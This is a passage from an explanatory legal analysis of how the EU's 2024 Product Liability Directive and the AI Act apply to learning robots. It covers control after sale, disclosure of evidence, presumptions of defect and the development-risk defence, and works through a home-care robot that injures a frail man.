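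The date for judging safety can also change. Under Article 7(2)(e), if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after sale, the court considers when that control ended. Article 4(5) defines control to include merely being able to supply software updates, directly or through others. A connected robot may therefore stay under its manufacturer's control for its whole working life, and a court could judge it by the higher expectations of later years. Izquierdo Grau notes a view that this should apply only to the software, so that courts would judge the hardware as it was at first sale. Keeping control also limits the manufacturer's defence that the defect arose later.

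The ten-year limit on claims is less suited to products that keep changing. If a robot sold in January 2027 learned something dangerous in 2038, anyone it then injured would be too late to claim. A new period begins only after a substantial modification. Under Recital 40, continuous learning can produce one, but where product safety law sets no threshold, the test in Article 4(18) is demanding. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also affect the hazard. Oddly, a manufacturer that foresaw the change may therefore still be protected by the original ten-year limit. Izquierdo Grau proposes starting the period when the manufacturer gives up control, but that is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 17.

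### Cybersecurity and the AI Act

A robot can also become dangerous because someone hacks it. Article 7(2)(f) makes safety-related cybersecurity requirements part of the test for defectiveness, and recital 32 confirms that a vulnerability can make a product defective. The court must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with the robot, such as other devices in a smart home. An update that closes a security hole does not in itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Without that rule, manufacturers might have a reason to delay fixes.

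The AI Act matters because a product is now defective if it lacks the safety that EU law requires. Izquierdo Grau describes the Act's duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, who must manage risks throughout a system's life under Article 9 and keep it accurate, robust and secure under Article 15. When such a system is a safety component of a machine, toy or lift, Article 25(3) places the provider's duties on the manufacturer that sells the product under its own name. Motor vehicles mostly remain under their own safety legislation.

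Once these duties apply to a robot, a victim could argue that it lacked the required safety because the manufacturer never checked what it might learn. A missing form would probably not be enough to show this, because the test concerns safety. A manufacturer that met every requirement of the AI Act could still lose, since the public may be entitled to expect more safety than the Act requires.

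## Proving the claim, and the defence of undiscoverable risk

A victim who has established that an AI system is a product must still prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Article 4 of the 1985 Directive placed this burden entirely on the victim. The Directive did not require producers to hand over documents and contained no presumptions in the victim's favour, so any such duty or presumption had to come from national law.

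National courts could make a claim easier to prove, within limits. Some accept evidence that a type of injury usually has a particular cause, and some lower the standard of proof in medical cases. In *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 judgment on vaccine injuries, the Court of Justice let French courts presume causation quite readily. But the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies noted that completely reversing the burden of proof would have breached Article 4. The group thought courts might well be as helpful to victims of AI, though not equally so in every member state.

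### Why AI makes proof expensive

An engineer can often find the broken part in a crashed car, but a trained model may not have one. The model's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings that no programmer wrote, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular output. The producer usually holds the technical documents and the logs, and several companies may have supplied the components. The victim has to pay an expert before knowing whether the claim is worth bringing.

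Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, examined these difficulties through three invented cases. They were researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but wrote in their own name. They looked for fairly mature robots that move among the public without close human control and could plausibly hurt a bystander. They excluded accidents that insurance would cover, such as those involving driverless cars, and victims who had a contract with the company. A team that included lawyers, engineers and social scientists chose the cases, listed possible causes and defendants, and asked what an expert witness could prove even with the defendant's cooperation. This method favours difficult claims, so the cases cannot show how often real victims' claims would fail.

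In the first case, a street-cleaning robot hits a colourful pushchair parked in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, and slightly injures the baby. The vision system may have mistaken the pushchair for part of the banner, perhaps because a recent update made the robot ignore uncertain detections. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the robot, or a hacker may have taken control of it. The expert might find that the pushchair was missing from the robot's list of detected objects and that the sensors were working. That would be good initial evidence, but the pushchair could still have rolled into the robot because its brake was off. The camera recordings might show whether this happened, if the robot saved them.

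In the second case, a delivery drone is landing when a child runs towards it from the next garden. The drone hits and seriously injures the child, then crashes into a parked car. If the drone keeps a list of moving obstacles, the expert can check whether it detected the child. If it did, the expert can examine the planned route, the wind and the rotor speeds, and perhaps reconstruct the accident. But if the manufacturer used a single model that converts raw sensor data directly into rotor commands, there is no list to check, and the expert can probably show only correlations. The victim's prospects therefore depend partly on how the manufacturer chose to design the drone.

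The third case involves a 1.3-metre-tall robot that helps autistic children at school and adapts to them. The researchers imagined that it hits a child with darker skin whom it fails to perceive and an autistic child who behaves unexpectedly, and that another child becomes dependent on it and depressed. A court might hesitate to infer a defect from the injury alone, because the robot's behaviour depends partly on the children it has met. The expert would also struggle to rule out misbehaviour by the children or poor supervision.

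Only the school robot learns during use. Fernández Llorca and colleagues assumed that regulators would not allow this in the cleaning robot or the drone, and they gave continued learning less importance than Cabral did. A model that has stopped learning can still be unpredictable if its training data included few examples of some situations, or if it fitted its training examples too closely. Fernández Llorca and colleagues thought a defendant might use this unpredictability as a defence by showing that the cleaning robot would have stopped in slightly different light. That evidence could also help the victim, since the public may expect the robot to notice a pushchair in any ordinary light.

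The researchers concluded that the law should ease the victim's burden, but left open how.

### Access to the producer's evidence

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) leaves the burden of proof with the victim but helps the victim in two ways, the first of which concerns evidence.

Under Article 9, a victim who has sued and shown that the claim is plausible can request relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also order a party to present technical material, such as several gigabytes of sensor logs, in an understandable form. Under Recital 42 in the Council of the European Union's text, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it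 has. Defendants can request evidence from victims too.

These rules don't help a victim who is still deciding whether to sue, because national law governs pre-trial disclosure. It also governs disclosure of evidence held by third parties. If the company that trained the cleaning robot's vision system is not a defendant, the baby's parents cannot use Article 9 to obtain its training data, though they could sue the company as the maker of a defective component.

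A defendant also cannot disclose a log that never existed. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted producers to build in logging where it was proportionate, and wanted courts to presume whatever the missing log would have proved. It considered logging suitable for driverless cars but not for a talking doll, because recording a child's conversations would do more harm than good. Under the narrower 2024 Directive, a missing log leads to a presumption of defect only if EU or national law required the product to keep one.

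### The presumptions

The second kind of help is a set of rebuttable presumptions in Article 10. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose under Article 9.
- The victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

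Once the victim has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. Recital 47 bases this presumption mainly on similar cases. That may work well for a drone that fails to detect people, but much less well for a child who becomes depressed after months with a school robot, because there will be few similar cases.

Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both when, even after disclosure, the victim faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The victim must show that whatever is to be presumed is at least likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity. The victim has to argue that the difficulties are excessive, but does not have to prove it or explain how the AI system works.

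Suppose an expert thinks it 70% probable that the drone was defective, but national law requires near certainty. The claim would fail under the ordinary rule but could succeed under Article 10(4). The victim would not have to analyse the drone's model. It might be enough to show that the child was in clear view of the cameras, the wind was moderate and the drone kept descending. The European Union did not define "likely", so the probability required is uncertain, and national courts may well set different thresholds.

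Under the experts' more generous proposal, the producer would have had to prove that there was no defect if the victim proved that the technology had caused the harm and if proving the defect was disproportionately difficult or expensive. The legislators expressly avoided reversing the burden of proof in this way. Article 10(4) therefore does not help a victim who can show only that a defect is possible.

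The defendant can rebut every presumption and dispute that the victim's difficulties were excessive. In the pushchair case, it might produce footage of the pushchair rolling into the robot's path. But if nobody can establish what happened, the uncertainty now counts against the defendant.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A producer can lose on all of these points and still avoid liability through the development-risk defence. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces the defence to the thalidomide scandal. About 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations after their mothers took the drug during pregnancy. A 1976 draft of the product liability directive would have made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, while the European Parliament wanted to exempt manufacturers from liability for such defects. As a compromise,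 the 1985 Directive included the defence but let each member state remove it, as Spain did for medicines and food.

The leading judgment on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British law allowed the defence if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The Court dismissed the action, partly because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had applied the law wrongly. But it interpreted the defence narrowly, requiring the producer to prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time, in any industry, would not have revealed the defect. The producer's own knowledge and the usual precautions in its industry are irrelevant.

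The Court added that the knowledge must have been accessible, and left national courts to decide what this means. If a researcher had described a flaw in a widely read journal, a robot maker could hardly defend itself by saying it had not seen the article. It could probably still use the defence if the flaw appeared only in a rival's confidential test results.

Unpredictable behaviour is not necessarily an undiscoverable defect. Suppose a robot's camera fails under a form of light interference that no scientist has described. Nobody could have tested for it, so the defence applies. The defence does not apply to the household robot that learned to push past people on the stairs, because its manufacturer knew that a machine that keeps learning may pick up dangerous habits, and could have restricted what it learned.

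The outcome may depend on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is the habit of pushing, perhaps no test before sale could have found it. If it is the lack of any safeguard against such habits, an engineer could have found it by reading the design. The second description seems better, because the public can reasonably expect a learning machine to have limits. This is close to the view of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which would have denied the defence wherever it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. The group's summary recommendation rejects the defence without stating this condition, but the group's reasons support only the narrower rule.

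Izquierdo Grau also thinks the defence suits AI badly, and expects it to remain relevant mainly to medicines and food. He argues that a driverless car's decisions are more predictable because they are based on data from its whole fleet. This is doubtful, since even that data may include nothing like the next emergency. He argues more convincingly that any product with AI is inherently somewhat unpredictable, so producers cannot call this an unknown risk. He takes a similar view of hacking. Because manufacturers can consult a European database of vulnerabilities and update their products, he finds it hard to imagine a weakness that they could not have detected or foreseen. That seems too confident, because a database can list only vulnerabilities that someone has already found.

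Cabral wrote before the legislators settled the final text. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have stopped member states from removing the defence, and he welcomed a Council amendment that restored some of their freedom to do so. The 2024 Directive includes a version of that amendment. He also inferred from the proposal that manufacturers could not use the defence while a product remained under their control, but the final Article 11(1)(e) expressly allows it during that period.

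### What the 2024 Directive changes

The European Union kept the defence for all products, including AI, against the experts' advice. However, scientific knowledge can now be judged either at the date of sale or during the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. Manufacturers may argue that the word "or" lets them choose the earlier date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a manufacturer able to update its robots must keep up with research for as long as it controls them.

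Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A government that wanted to exclude the defence for care robots would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. The same accident could therefore lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

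The later-defect defence changed more. Under the 1985 Directive, a producer could invoke it fairly easily for a machine that had since changed itself. The experts wanted producers to remain liable for later defects while they controlled updates. Article 11(2) largely adopts this advice, removing the defence if the defect comes from software, a related digital service, a substantial modification or a missing safety update, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Recital 50 expressly includes machine-learning algorithms.

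The rule on missing updates is odd because, according to recital 51, the Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. A manufacturer may therefore stop supporting its robots, but if it could still have fixed a dangerous flaw, it cannot escape liability by proving that the flaw appeared after the sale.

### A home-care robot under both directives

Suppose a robot helps a frail man out of his armchair. It learns from household data, and his strong, impatient daughter often uses it too. Over several months, the robot shortens each lift from six seconds to two. Eight months after purchase, it pulls the man up so fast that he falls and breaks his hip. The manufacturer stores the logs and can send updates. The table compares a robot that reached the market in January 2026 with one that reached it in January 2027, in a country that has transposed the 2024 Directive.

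| Issue | January 2026: 1985 Directive | January 2027: 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | The resident proves it | The resident proves it |
| Robot's logs | National law decides whether he can see them | The manufacturer must disclose what is necessary once his claim is plausible |
| Defect | The resident proves it | The resident proves it or relies on a presumption |
| Causal link | The resident proves it | The resident proves it or relies on a presumption |
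| Later-defect defence | Open to the manufacturer | Closed, because the manufacturer controls the software |
| Development-risk defence | Open, unless national law excludes it | Open, unless national law excludes it |

With the older robot, the manufacturer will argue that the machine lifted people gently when delivered and that the fault developed in the man's home. If the court sees the two-second lift as the defect, this argument will probably succeed. The man's lawyer should therefore argue that the robot was already defective on delivery, because nothing in its design stopped it from learning to lift too fast. To prove that, the man will need an expert and probably the design documents, which national law may not let him obtain.

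If he succeeds, the manufacturer can still raise the development-risk defence, but it would have to prove that no one could have discovered the missing limit, even with the most advanced knowledge of 2026. Engineers have long known how to cap a machine's speed, so this defence should fail.

With the newer robot, the man can ask for the logs, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer wrongly withholds them. Once disclosed, the logs show the lifts getting faster, but this may not be an obvious malfunction, since a quick lift might suit another user. If a mandatory safety rule limits how fast such robots may lift people, breaking it creates a presumption of defect. Without such a rule, he can try to prove the defect from the logs or rely on Article 10(4). Causation is easier to prove, because a fall is a typical result of lifting a frail person too fast. The manufacturer might in turn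 ask for the family's own videos of the robot, hoping to show that he tripped.

The manufacturer can't rely on the robot having learned the fast lift after the sale. It can still raise the development-risk defence, but that defence is even weaker than it was for the older robot, because the manufacturer would have found the trend with a simple check of its own logs during those eight months.

The result would be less certain if the manufacturer had sent an update that capped the speed and the family had not installed it. The manufacturer would not be responsible for a missing update, but the dangerous behaviour would still come from its software, so it probably still could not use the later-defect defence. The court could reduce the man's compensation if his failure to install the update was negligent.

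### Is this still strict liability?

In both versions, much of the argument is about whether the manufacturer should have built in a speed limit, which is close to asking whether it was careless. This gives some support to Hacker's (2023) view, in *The European AI Liability Directives*, that the contrast between the fault-based AI Liability Directive and the "supposedly strict" product liability proposal is fictional. He called the Commission's approach half-hearted because it relied mainly on disclosure and narrowly defined presumptions.

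Part of this criticism concerns only the 2022 proposals. Hacker objected to having two poorly coordinated directives and wanted a single regulation, but the Commission has since withdrawn one of the two. He also thought the proposals should not have borrowed the AI Act's definition of high-risk systems for liability purposes. That objection matters much less now, because the 2024 Directive applies to products whether or not the AI Act classes them as high-risk. His complaint about disclosure and presumptions still applies, because the final Directive relies on both.

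Hacker proposed what he called truly strict liability for high-risk systems that society does not expect to cause any harm, such as driverless vehicles and medical AI. Smaller companies and lower-risk systems would face general presumptions of defect, fault and causation. If a care robot fell into the stricter category, the man with the broken hip would presumably not have to discuss speed limits. But the manufacturer might have to pay even when its robot was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. Under the 2024 Directive, the manufacturer is not liable in that situation, but a victim with a good claim must first persuade a court that a defect was likely, usually with the help of an expert.
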